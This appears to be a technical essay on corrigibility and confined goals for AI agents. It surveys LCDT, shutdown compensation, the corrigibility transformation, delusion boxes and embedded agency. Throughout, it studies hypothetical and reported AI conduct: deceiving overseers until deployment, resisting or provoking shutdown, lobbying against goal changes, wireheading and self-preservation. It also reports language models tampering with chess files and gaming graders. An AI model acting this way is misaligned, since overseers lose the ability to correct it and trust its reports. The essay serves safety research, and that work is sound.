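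The preferences still drifted, even when the system recommended articles at random, because in this simulation any exposure to a topic increases interest in it. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They know of no way to prove that a system is stable. An operator's judgement may well withstand a few honest progress reports, but it is much less clear that it would withstand a year of fluent reports from a system that is usually right.

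The calculation is also difficult because it combines what the agent does with how the operators would have behaved if it had done something else, and a designer can't observe both in a single run. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't identify the effect beyond a single time step. The designer needs a simulation or further assumptions, as well as a causal graph and some way to observe the delicate variable, which is hard to do when that variable is a person's beliefs.

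### LCDT: choosing as if nobody will react

A path-specific objective protects only the variables that somebody has marked. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger (2021) propose lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), a rule that covers every other agent at once. Before choosing, an LCDT agent edits its causal model by cutting the last arrow on every path from its current decision to another agent's decision or to its own later decisions. It replaces each cut arrow with a fixed expectation about the decision it pointed to, then picks the action with the best consequences in the edited model.

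The agent makes these cuts only when choosing an action, so it can still learn that people react to it. It can't use this knowledge to make the choice.

The aim is to rule out deception, as one of their test problems illustrates. An agent goes through some training stages, where an overseer is watching, and then some deployment stages, where nobody is. It can't tell which stage it is in. Defecting in training earns 1 point and ends the run, defecting in deployment earns 4, and cooperating moves the agent to the next stage. If it never defects, it earns nothing. With one stage of each kind, an agent that always defects scores 1. An agent that defects with probability *p* at each stage has an expected score of *p* + 4*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of about 1.56 at *p* = 5/8. The agent therefore scores higher on average if it sometimes cooperates in the hope of reaching deployment.

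An LCDT agent always defects because it assumes that nothing it does in training can affect the overseer. Only the deployment stages matter to its choice, and defecting is best there. Hubinger wants this behavior because such an agent misbehaves in training if and only if it would misbehave in deployment, which gives its developers a chance to see the problem and correct it.

This change greatly limits what the agent can do. Shimi and Hubinger admit that an LCDT agent can't ask a person to open a door, because it doesn't believe that asking will make a difference. If its score is a person's approval of its answer, it has no preference among answers. Koen Holtman, a researcher who works on related designs, wrote in the comments that an LCDT agent might do well with a reward from a sensor, and would then have less reason to manipulate bystanders.

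LCDT cuts the causal arrows from an agent's current decision to its own later decisions, which causes trouble even if the agent works alone. Suppose a prover can spend its first hour on lemma A or lemma B, and either would give it an 80% chance of finishing if it builds on that lemma afterwards. An ordinary planner would pick one and expect to follow it up, but an LCDT agent assumes its current choice can't change what it does later. If it expects an even chance of continuing with A or with B, it rates each lemma at 40% and would prefer a method with a 50% chance of success that needs no follow-up. An agent already confident of continuing with A would have good reason to start on A and could plan normally, but then long-term plans are possible again. Shimi and Hubinger give the example of an agent that starts building a paperclip factory because it expects its later self to carry on. They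 also tried a weaker rule that lets influence pass through one decision before cutting it, but an agent using it went back to deceiving people.

The rule also needs a test for what counts as an agent. If the model represents a person as a large collection of neurons, with no single part marked as an agent, LCDT permits any manipulation of the neurons. Shimi and Hubinger hope that learned models will mark agents naturally, as language models may need to do to reproduce human writing.

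Joe Collman raised two further objections in the comments. In the first, the agent burns a kite that somebody is flying. The person can't go on flying it, but the agent has to assume that its action doesn't affect what they do next. It ends up nearly certain that there is no kite and fairly confident that somebody is flying it. Holtman pictured the person miming with an invisible kite. Hubinger accepted the incoherence, since it exists only at the moment of decision and doesn't spoil what the agent learns. Collman replied that the agent might then delete itself to free disk space, assuming that its later self will carry on regardless. Hubinger answered that it would do this in training, where people could see and correct it.

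Collman's other objection concerns an agent that changes the effect of a person's choice without changing the choice. If a person is about to press button A, the agent can rewire the buttons so that A does what B used to do. LCDT allows this, because the rewiring doesn't pass through the person's decision. Shimi replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the wiring. Collman agreed, but worried that after people had trained away every case they noticed, the cases they missed would remain.

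Shimi and Hubinger's main answer to these problems is to use LCDT more narrowly, for an agent that imitates HCH. HCH is an idealised process in which a person answers questions with the help of simulated copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The agent only has to match the process's output, so it doesn't need to influence anyone. But if parts of its internal simulation count as agents, it can't properly work out the effects of adjusting them. Hubinger called this a real concern.

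Hubinger's reply about the agent that deletes itself and Shimi's reply about the buttons both depend on people spotting bad behaviour during training. It is reasonable to expect people to notice a deletion, but much less so to expect them to notice a subtly rewired button.

### Paying for a halt

A designer can also leave the agent's model of the world unchanged and add to its score the points it loses when the operators halt it. If they halt the puzzle agent after puzzle 50, it misses 50 points, so the designer adds 50 and the agent gets 100 whether they halt it or not.

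| Payment on a halt | Score if halted | Expected score at a 20% risk | What the agent would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 90 | Up to 7.5 points to cut the risk to 5% |
| 40 | 90 | 98 | Up to 1.5 points to cut the risk to 5% |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | Nothing |
| 60 | 110 | 102 | Up to 8 points to make a halt certain |

The compensation has to be exactly right. At 40 points the agent still resists a halt a little, and at 60 it has a reason to provoke one, perhaps by frightening its operators. The right amount also changes as the agent works, and after puzzle 80 it would be 20 points. If the agent's computer were so slow that it could solve only 45 of the last 50 puzzles, 50 points would be too many.

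Thorstad drops the usual requirement that agents never cause shutdown requests, because he doesn't assume that encouraging shutdown is undesirable when their actions would lead to catastrophe. But the agent that is rewarded too much for shutdown wants to be halted in every run, including the harmless ones, so operators could not use its requests to identify danger.

Soares and colleagues considered compensation in *Corrigibility* under the name "utility indifference" and rejected it. Hudson (2024), in *Simplifying Corrigibility*, calls it a fragile knife-edge and says nobody knows how to build it into current machine-learning systems. Compensation can also give the agent an incentive to manipulate information, because the amount depends on how much utility the agent expected, and an agent that can raise its own expectation receives more.

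### Holtman's car factory

Holtman worked out a full version in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*. The agent has a fixed outer reward function, which refers to an inner one that people can replace through a terminal. When they replace it, the outer function adds a balancing payment:

payment = value expected under the old reward function − value expected under the new one

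For a halt after puzzle 50, this is 50 − 0 = 50. The agent works out both values itself, so the designer doesn't have to guess the amount.

Holtman proves that an agent that plans perfectly with this compensating term always acts exactly as if its current inner reward function were going to last forever, and that it is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. Both proofs require the terminal to send the previous reward function as well as the current one. The proof of indifference also requires that the copies of these signals inside the agent's processor affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions.

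He tested the design on a simulated car factory. The agent makes ten cars per step and at first earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the sixth step, people decide that they want electric cars and change the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent can delay them by making nine petrol cars in a step and spending the rest of its resources on lobbying. Without the payment, the agent lobbied as soon as lobbying had any noticeable effect. When each round of lobbying delayed the change by two steps, the agent prevented it entirely. With the payment, the agent never lobbied, however well lobbying worked.

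In a more complicated version, Holtman added a rule that people break into the factory and wreck the petrol equipment if petrol production continues after the change. The agent with the payment then sometimes lobbied. No break-in happens in the actual run, but the payment depends on an imagined future in which the agent ignores the new instructions and people break in. That makes the payment smaller than what the agent could earn by delaying the change. The agent lobbied when its lobbying power was moderate and stopped when it was high, because it could then hold off the break-in in the imagined future. Holtman finds this encouraging for more capable agents. The result also shows that indifference to the signal doesn't guarantee indifference to the people who send it.

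Acting as though the goal will never change leads to what Holtman calls "bureaucratic blindness". In one simulation, the agent stopped making cars for a step to build extra petrol equipment just before the switch to electric cars, and never used the equipment. It had a perfect model of the world and could predict the switch, but its reward gave it no reason to act on the prediction. Holtman compares it to civil servants who go on approving solar-panel grants under the current rules until the day the rules change. This blindness can be useful in an organisation, because a project team that plans as if its budget is fixed won't spend the budget lobbying to keep it.

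This change to the objective causes more trouble when the agent has to maintain something it will need only later. In another simulation, the electric-car equipment would break at step 10 unless the agent spent step 3 on maintenance. The agent had no use for electric cars at step 3, so it skipped the maintenance and sat idle after the equipment broke. Holtman fixed this with a penalty of 10,000 points for losing the ability to make electric cars. A designer can add similar penalties for other abilities, but only those they think of in advance.

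The agent may also be far from indifferent to the terminal itself, since it could use the components as spare parts.

### Turner's incoherence result

Compensation leaves the agent indifferent between accepting and resisting correction, but a designer would rather have an agent that prefers to accept it. Alex Turner argued that such a preference is impossible for a large class of goals. His result and the replies to it appear in *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?*, an online discussion. VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose axioms give the conditions under which preferences amount to maximising expected utility.

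Turner's agent ends up at A, B or C, and its utility depends only on which. Early on, it can disable correction and then go wherever it likes. If it doesn't, people choose where it goes. Suppose it values B at 2 and the others at 1. If people plan to send it to A, it will disable correction. If they plan to send it to B, it does equally well either way. It is willing to accept every possible correction only if it values all three places equally, and then it has no reason to do anything.

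The utility function could also count whether people corrected the agent. If being corrected is worth 5 extra points, the agent will accept any correction. But if people have no plans to correct it, it has a reason to manipulate them into doing so.

A commenter replied that the argument covers only utility functions over final states. A function over the whole history can also score how the agent reached the final state. Another commenter showed that compensation works in Turner's toy world, provided that disabling correction also gets a low score. The agent is then indifferent to whether it manipulates anyone. Turner pointed out that manipulation is still "weakly optimal", meaning it ties for best. An agent that breaks ties at random will sometimes manipulate people.

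### The corrigibility transformation

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* avoids the exact payment and breaks the tie in favour of accepting updates. It scores each action when the agent chooses it, whatever final state follows. The construction has three parts:

1. Give the agent the power to refuse any update at no cost, as a yes-or-no choice attached to each action.
2. Reward each action at once with the score that the original goal would lead the agent to expect if it refused updates. The agent gets this reward whether or not it refuses.
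3. Add a small bonus for choosing to accept.

The reward for action *a* is *Q*(*a*, refuse), plus a bonus *δ* if the agent accepts, where *Q* is the expected score under the original goal.

Suppose the puzzle agent can cut the risk of a halt from 20% to 5% by giving up 3 points' worth of work, and the bonus is 1 point.

| What the agent does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Works and accepts a halt | 90 | 101 |
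| Works and refuses a halt | 100 | 100 |
| Influences its operators and accepts a halt | 94.5 | 98 |
| Influences its operators and refuses a halt | 97 | 97 |

An agent with the original goal and no power to refuse would influence its operators, since 94.5 is more than 90. With that power, it would just work and refuse. The first part matters because an agent that can refuse without losing anything has no reason to put effort into influencing its operators. Under the transformed goal, the agent works and accepts.

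Unlike the compensation for a halt, the bonus doesn't have to be exact, because any positive amount breaks the tie. The agent gets it for being willing to accept an update, even if none arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one. The reward is myopic, as in *MONA*, but it comes from the agent's own forecast rather than an overseer's approval. The agent receives the reward before it carries out the action, so it can't use that action to raise the reward by changing its beliefs or its goal.

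Hudson proves that an agent with the transformed goal accepts updates and loses no performance before an update is requested, provided that the original goal does not include its own survival as an end in itself. The performance result also requires that an action lead to the same results whichever goal the agent has, apart from changes to the goal itself. Blocking an update by any other means must leave the agent at least slightly worse off by its own goal, or it will have no reason to prefer leaving the update channel alone. The method also requires developers to build an agent that can refuse updates and rely on the bonus to ensure that it never does.

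In a small grid world, Hudson trained agents to reach a target past a tile that had a 90% chance of requesting a shutdown. In the basic version of the test, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the maximum possible. None of the alternatives reached 10%, including one that got a large reward for shutting down. An agent that could not refuse shutdown went out of its way to disable the tile in about 62% of runs, so banning refusal led it to avoid shutdown another way. In a fruit-picking experiment with plenty of fruit, a large reward worked nearly as well as the transformation. Hudson also tested the idea on language models using only prompts, and they became much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could get them shut down. However, prompting a model is very different from training it on the transformed reward.

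### What each method asks of the designer

| Method | What the designer must supply | What usefulness is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | A list of delicate variables, their natural values and a causal model | Any benefit that comes through those variables |
| LCDT | A reliable way to mark agents in the model | Requests, teaching, cooperation and much planning over several steps |
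| Holtman's payment | Accurate values for the old and new goals at the moment of change | Preparation for changes that people are about to make |
| Corrigibility transformation | A working power to refuse and good forecasts of what refusing would lead to | Preparation for updates, since every forecast assumes that the agent refuses them |

For a single off-switch, the transformation looks like the best of these methods. It needs no model of how the operators think, and forecasting errors don't affect the preference for accepting, because the same forecast goes into both scores. It helps less with influence unrelated to updates, such as a recommender's effect on its users' politics. A path-specific objective fits better there, if the designer can build the causal model. LCDT makes an agent so much less useful that it makes sense mainly for the imitation task that Shimi and Hubinger have in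 mind.

### Not valuing influence is weaker than avoiding it

All four methods are meant to remove a reason to manipulate the operators, but none gives the agent a reason to avoid manipulating them. Farquhar and colleagues describe a recommender with no incentive to change anyone's politics. If the articles a certain user finds most interesting also happen to radicalise that user, it would recommend them anyway. Similarly, the prover with a causally local goal turned off its activity log to save time, even though this alarmed the operators and led them to stop the run.

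A designer who wants the agent to protect human control has to put that into the objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this with several utilities in strict order of priority. For example, a utility that is 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't could rank above the ordinary task. No amount of progress on the task can then make up for a broken switch, so the agent has a reason to keep the switch working.

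But this goal now gives the agent a stake in the switch, which is hardware outside its sandbox, and in whatever might damage the switch, including an operator who unplugs it to install a better one.

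## Goals about a simulated world and the computer that runs it

Whether a goal about a simulated game leaves out hardware like the off-switch depends on what "win the game" refers to.

Suppose a computer runs a game of chess between an agent, playing White, and an ordinary chess program. It is White's turn, and a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in three moves. One part of the computer's memory holds the position of every piece. A separate cell holds the result, which starts at 0 and becomes 1 if the game software detects a win for White. If the designer tells the agent to win, that could mean at least three things:

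- A **mathematical goal** concerns which moves win under the rules of chess.
- A **machine goal** concerns the states that this particular computer passes through. The agent succeeds if the stored pieces go from the present position to checkmate.
- A **score goal** concerns the number in the result cell.

In an ordinary game, the same moves satisfy all three goals. An action can satisfy one goal but not another when something happens to the substrate, the physical hardware that runs the simulated world.

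| Event | Mathematical goal | Machine goal | Score goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody halts the game before checkmate | No effect | The agent fails | The agent fails |
| The power fails an hour after White wins | No effect | No effect | The agent loses its 1, if the 1 has to last |
| Somebody rearranges the stored pieces so that Black is in checkmate | No effect | A win only if the goal ignores how the pieces got there | A win if the software then records one |
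| Somebody writes a 1 into the result cell | No effect | No effect | A win |

If the operators have a 10% chance of halting the game early, and the agent would otherwise be certain to win, removing that chance is worth 0.1 to an agent with a machine goal or a score goal and nothing to an agent with a mathematical goal.

The wording of a machine goal affects what the agent has reason to do. The agent can win by editing the board if only the final position counts, but doing so would ruin the game if every move has to be legal. The goal might also allow any computer to finish the game, which would make the agent less dependent on the computer now running it but give it a reason to copy the game onto others.

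### Does the hardware drop out of a mathematical goal?

Whether the queen sacrifice wins is a fact about chess. It doesn't depend on whether the computer exists, and the agent can't affect it. If the agent's utility is 1 whenever White has a winning move, it gets 1 whether it plays the sacrifice, resigns or does nothing. Such an agent has no reason to protect the hardware, but it also has no reason to play chess.

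The designer therefore has to define the goal in terms of the agent's output without referring to the computer. One way is to treat the agent's program as a mathematical function from positions to moves. The goal is then for this function to return a winning move for the current position.

The function's output is already fixed, so it is puzzling how the agent could control it. *Controlling Constant Programs*, an online post on decision theory, discusses how an agent can control a program of this kind. For example, a "world program" could take no input, run a copy of the agent's program on the position, and return 1 if the move wins and 0 if it doesn't. The result is determined, but the agent doesn't know it before choosing. The agent can still work out that the world program returns 1 if the agent's program returns the sacrifice and 0 if it returns a losing pawn move, so it chooses the sacrifice.

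This goal does not depend on the hardware. If somebody shuts off the computer while the agent is thinking, the function still has the same value, just as a long multiplication still has an answer if nobody finishes it. This is better than a causally local goal, under which a shutdown still lowers the agent's score.

But this works only if the program has a fixed limit on how many steps it can take, so that its output doesn't depend on how long somebody lets it run, and receives nothing from outside while it computes. If it can send the position to a faster computer and read the reply, its move depends on that reply, and a good reply depends on a physical machine being switched on. A human opponent's moves cause the same problem. An opponent that is a deterministic chess program doesn't, because the designer can write it into the world program.

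The designer should probably also restrict the output to legal moves, because a goal that scores only the move gives the same score whether the agent returns the move alone or adds a misleading note to the operators.

Somebody presumably wants to see the move. If the goal is for a winning move to appear on the screen, a power cut can make the agent fail, so the goal is about a machine again. It is easy to slip in the same way from a goal about a theorem to a goal about a machine. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, once suggested that an AI built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Those supercomputers could well affect whether the AI finds a proof, although they wouldn't change whether the hypothesis is true.

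A designer can keep the agent's goal mathematical by leaving it to people to run the program and get the move from it. If they stop the program early, they don't get the move. The goal gives the agent no reason to prevent that, or to help if the screen breaks.

### The delusion box

At the other extreme, an agent with a score goal cares about a number that it might be able to change directly. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analyses a closely related case, in which an agent has access to a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets the agent alter its inputs before they reach it. In the chess example, the box could be software between the game and the agent that replaces a report of a loss with a report of a win.

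The agents in their analysis are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and always finds the best plan. No real computer could run it. The box at first passes everything through unchanged, but with each action the agent can also give the box a new program. Ring and Orseau consider four agents:

- A reinforcement learner programs the box to report the maximum reward at every step.
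- A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is to observe certain things, programs the box to show them.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which wants to predict its next input correctly, programs the box to produce something predictable.
- A knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can. The box would hide the real environment from it, so it doesn't use the box consistently.

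The argument about the reinforcement learner is short. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let *r* be its average reward per step, between 0 and 1, if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P* × 1. Not using it is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1, which generously assumes perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time

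*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

If the chess agent averages half the maximum reward, it will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent may try the box at a much lower probability of success, because its utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. If an honest win takes ten steps and a faked one takes one, the box is worth trying at any probability of success above 1 in 512.

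Ring and Orseau offer these as arguments and give proofs only where they could. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this type, shows something similar in a small grid world. An agent that can plan six steps ahead searches for a dispenser that gives rewards. Once a "self-modification" tile comes within that range, the agent abandons the search and heads straight for the tile. After that, everything it perceives carries the maximum reward, and it has no further incentive to do anything useful.

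### Why a self-rewarding agent still needs its computer

Daniel Dewey, a researcher on AI goals, argued in 2011 that an agent that feeds itself false wins may still be harmful. Even an AI that only rewards itself, he argued, may go on acquiring energy, space, time and freedom from interference to make sure that nobody stops it.

Ring and Orseau reach a similar result by letting the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the only possible replacement for the agent's program is a "simpleton" that always sets the box to output zero. The original program sets its own reward to 1, so the agent's reward is 1 while its code is intact and 0 otherwise. An agent that aims only to preserve its code has the same utility function, so the two behave identically in this case.

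The box in this case falsifies only the reward, so the agent still gets accurate information about the world and can look out for threats. If it plans 10,000 steps ahead, it can lose up to 10,000 points by being switched off, and it has no chess game to draw its attention away from that risk.

The goal-seeking agent is harder to predict, because it has to replace its observations to fake success, and then it can't see danger coming. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first find a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. It might instead pursue its real goal.

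*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* questions whether such an agent could defend itself. A reinforcement learner of the kind then in use might not model itself, in which case it couldn't protect or improve its own hardware. Ring and Orseau's agent doesn't have this limitation, since its code is part of the environment it reasons about. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test problems, likewise assumes that an agent in the real world is a program on a computer that is part of its environment. Relying on an agent never learning that it runs on such a computer would be a poor safety measure.

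An agent might also rewrite its goal to make success easy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) describes the worry that an agent would switch to a trivially achievable goal and then strive only to survive. Bostrom's argument that agents have a reason to keep their current goals counts against this.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes a remedy for the delusion box: calculate utility from the agent's model of the environment instead of from its observations. A chess agent built this way would use what it sees to estimate where the pieces are, then score the estimated position. Faking its inputs would make the estimate worse without moving the pieces. This removes the attraction of the box, but it gives the agent a machine goal, so the agent still fails if somebody halts the game.

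### A radio that should have been an oscillator

A search process can end up using the substrate even though nobody gave it a goal about hardware. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the classic case, an attempt to evolve an oscillator (a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal) without capacitors. Layzell had built a board with ten transistors that a computer could connect in different ways through programmable switches. An evolutionary algorithm proposed circuits, tested each one on the real board, and bred new circuits from those that scored best.

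The target was 25 kilohertz. The score rewarded a steady frequency close to the target, but it also rewarded a strong output, even if the output was just noise. Layzell had found that evolution never got started without this extra reward, because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate.

Of 20 runs, 10 produced genuine oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but the experimenters found with an oscilloscope that they did not oscillate stably. These circuits seemed to be picking up radio signals from nearby PCs and amplifying them. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond test to earn a good score.

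Some of the genuine oscillators also depended on their surroundings, and stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was connected, because it gave them a path to ground.

This result shows that the task "make an oscillator" does little to constrain a search guided only by a measurement. Nobody had listed the PCs or the soldering iron as part of the experiment, or would have included them in a diagram of it. The result isn't evidence about what an intelligent agent would want, because an evolutionary algorithm has no goals or beliefs.

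Bird and Layzell also argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because whoever writes a simulation has to decide in advance which influences can reach the circuit, and nobody would have simulated the PCs. This argument favours simulated worlds. An agent that can only submit legal chess moves has no access to the computer, just as simulated transistors would have had no access to the radio waves. The protection disappears if the agent also gets a command line.

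### Chess and an island, with a command line

Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, studied this situation with chess in 2025. They asked language models to beat a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, interfered with the game's files instead of trying to outplay the engine. Interfering with the files would be a sensible plan under a score goal, or under a machine goal that counts only the final position, but not under a mathematical goal, because editing a file doesn't make a bad move good.

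The study doesn't establish that the models had either goal in any lasting sense. The models may have taken "win" as permission to use whatever was available. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) call the chess setting a toy one and test a wider range of tasks in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*.

An agent may investigate what runs a simulated world even when it has nothing to win there. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) had coding agents control a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents had no task or score, and their instructions described them as curious and easily bored. In the main experiment, 13 agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, each spent 30 hours on the island. The researchers restored the island to its starting state every hour but let the agents keep their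 notes.

In early runs without a sandbox, some agents read the source code that defined the island. Some found other runs in progress and began interacting with them. Others worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment, and wrote notes about what it might be testing. Cloos and colleagues don't report how many agents did any of these things. For the main runs, they gave each agent its own restricted view of the file system and no network connection except to the island.

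The episode gives some reason to doubt that an agent will treat a simulated world as the only world there is. These agents had a body, an island and plenty to do, yet some of them found the simulation's underlying files. Reading source code is not tampering, though, and a curious agent that isn't trying to win has no reason to cheat.

One of the sandboxed agents behaved differently from an agent with a score goal. It had recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then checked the timings and found it had been catching the cube again before the cube had really flown. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Nobody was going to reward it either way, so this is only a hint, but it seems to have cared more about the juggling than about the number in its notes.

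The island also exposed a problem with mathematical goals. Six of the 13 agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump picks up the jump's speed and goes much higher. The researchers hadn't known this was possible. A coding model had added the rule without being asked to while writing the island's program. If the goal had been to throw a block as high as possible "in this world", it would have been unclear whether such a throw counted. A mathematical goal has to refer either to the rules the designers had in mind or to the rules in the code, and for anything more complicated than chess the two will probably differ somewhere.

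### Which goal would training produce?

Suppose a designer chooses a mathematical goal and trains an agent on a million ordinary chess games. Good moves lead to won positions, which put a 1 in the result cell. Agents with any of the three goals would play the same moves and earn the same rewards, so the designer can't tell from the games which goal the agent has learned. Boxed Myopic AI had the same problem with its stored rewards, and relied on a penalty for memory use to resolve it.

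The three goals lead to different behaviour only when the correct answer and the recorded score conflict. Two of the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues create this conflict. In one, the model has to write a program that passes a set of checks, but one check passes only if the output is wrong. The model gets three attempts, sees the results after each, and can decline to submit anything. In the other, the model answers a multiple-choice question after being told that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. A model that cared only about the correct answer would fail the faulty check in the first test and miss the top score in the second.

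Many models did the opposite. Every leading model in the study exploited the scoring at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. The multiple-choice test and the easier version of the programming test were among the three settings with the highest rates. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest overall rates, and Grok 4 had the highest. All three are now old models.

The effect of training is more worrying for the designer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was the first after further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model exploited the scoring more often in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. Averaged over the models, the rate rose by 43% in settings without programming and by 301% in settings with programming. The training had included many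 programming problems.

Some of this increase reflects ability, because the earlier models sometimes got too little done in the more complicated settings to exploit anything. A model that submits an answer to satisfy a grader may also believe that this is what the user wants. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training gave the models a score goal, but it also doesn't support the hope that training will favour a mathematical goal by default.

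The designer could add positions where the result cell is wrong and reward the agent for playing the right move anyway. This is feasible for chess because a second program can check the move. But that program also has to store its verdict somewhere before the training process can use it. An agent whose goal was to maximise the stored verdict would do just as well in training as one that cared about chess.

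## Where the agent ends and its environment begins

The program that chooses the chess moves also runs on a computer, often the same one that stores the board. People can stop, copy or edit that program as easily as they can edit the board. A confined goal is therefore only as clear as the division between the agent and the rest of the world.

### AIXI's two channels

A Cartesian boundary is an assumed fixed division between an agent and its environment, crossed only by set inputs and outputs. The name comes from Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances. AIXI, the theoretical agent behind the delusion-box analysis, has such a boundary. At each step it sends out an action and receives an observation and a reward, and nothing else crosses. It chooses its action like this:

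1. It considers every program that would have turned its past actions into the observations and rewards it has received.
2. It gives a program of *ℓ* bits a weight of 2^−*ℓ*, so each extra bit halves the weight.
3. It works out which plan earns the most future reward, averaged over these programs.
4. It takes the first action of that plan.

None of these programs contains AIXI, because the environments are computable and AIXI is not, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*. They compare this kind of agent to Alexei, a video game player who sees only the screen, touches only the controller and never has to think about his own brain. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, make the same comparison and add that AIXI assumes its policy stays fixed whatever happens in the environment.

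AIXI therefore cannot represent an operator editing its code. At most, it could suspect that no more reward follows certain events, so it is a poor guide to whether a real agent would resist retraining. Its ignorance is also unsafe. Orseau and Ring (2012) warn in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent may take large risks if it doesn't recognise that something could alter its memory or computer. For example, it might see no harm in wiping the disk that holds its own program.

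### Two boundaries in one goal

A sandbox goal usually needs one boundary around the agent and another around the domain. The formula for a causally local goal separates what the agent does, what happens outside and what happens in the domain, so using it requires sorting every physical event into one of the three. The domain's boundary was already hard to draw, because the theorem prover's computer fits neither inside nor outside the domain.

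The agent's boundary is no easier to draw. The prover consists of its weights, the trained numbers that determine what it does, but it may also have working notes, scripts and a second copy of itself that it runs to check lemmas. If the copy is part of the agent, its messages to the operators are the agent's own actions. If the copy is part of the outside world, a causally local goal gives the prover no credit for lemmas the copy checks. The prover may even keep its notes in the file it is supposed to fill, which would put part of the agent inside the domain.

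### Agents made of parts

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. They call agents like her embedded. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as its environment. Any AI system that people build is embedded. Its operators can copy its weights, retrain it, or run a copy in advance to see what it will do.

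AIXI could not model an overseer that was also an AIXI, even with unlimited computing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing a second AIXI is not among those the first one considers, so results that assume it considers the true environment do not apply. Wyeth and Hutter favour a fix that uses "reflective oracles", which let agents reason about others like themselves by giving random answers where self-reference would lead to a paradox. These agents still need unlimited computation.

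Self-knowledge causes a different problem for causally local goals, which depend on what the outside world would have been like if the agent had taken a default action. An agent that knows its own program may be able to work out what it will do, and then "if I had done something else" contradicts what it knows. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what each choice leads to, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this is better, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the statement "taking $5 yields $5, and taking $10 yields $0":

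1. If the statement has a proof, an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of the statement is then true. So is the second, because in logic a claim about what follows from something false is automatically true.
3. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent's own logic can establish this.
4. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove "if this has a proof, it is true", it can prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and the agent takes the $5.

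A prover that reasoned this way could reach absurd conclusions about what its operators would have done under the default action. Demski and Garrabrant use the banknote example to illustrate that nobody has a satisfactory theory of such "what ifs" for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. They don't expect future machines to struggle with banknotes. A designer can avoid the problem by calculating the default from outside the agent, but then has to predict what the operators would do.

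### When the agent's later choices are among the causes

The prover has ten hours, and what its file contains at the end depends mostly on what it does later in the run. For an embedded agent, the future self "is just another part of the environment", as Demski and Garrabrant write, and other people can change that self.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the operators will retrain the prover after five hours to work on something else. The prover has a 40% chance of finishing by then and a 90% chance in a full run, so its overall chance of finishing is 80%, the same as when the operators might switch it off. The prover therefore has a stake in whether its weights are changed, even though its goal mentions only the file.

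A causally local goal is supposed to stop the prover from gaining anything by protecting them. Whether it does depends on where the designer puts the weights:

| Where the weights belong | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The agent | The diagram has no place for retraining, so the designer can't see the incentive to prevent it |
| The domain | The prover gets full credit for protecting its weights |
| The outside world | The prover gets no credit for anything it achieves through its own later work |

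Like LCDT, the last option would prevent an agent from starting on a lemma and relying on itself to continue. It seems better to hold the operators' edits fixed, as a path-specific objective would, but still count the prover's ordinary influence on its later self. This rule does not cover changes the prover makes without any operator, such as starting a helper program.

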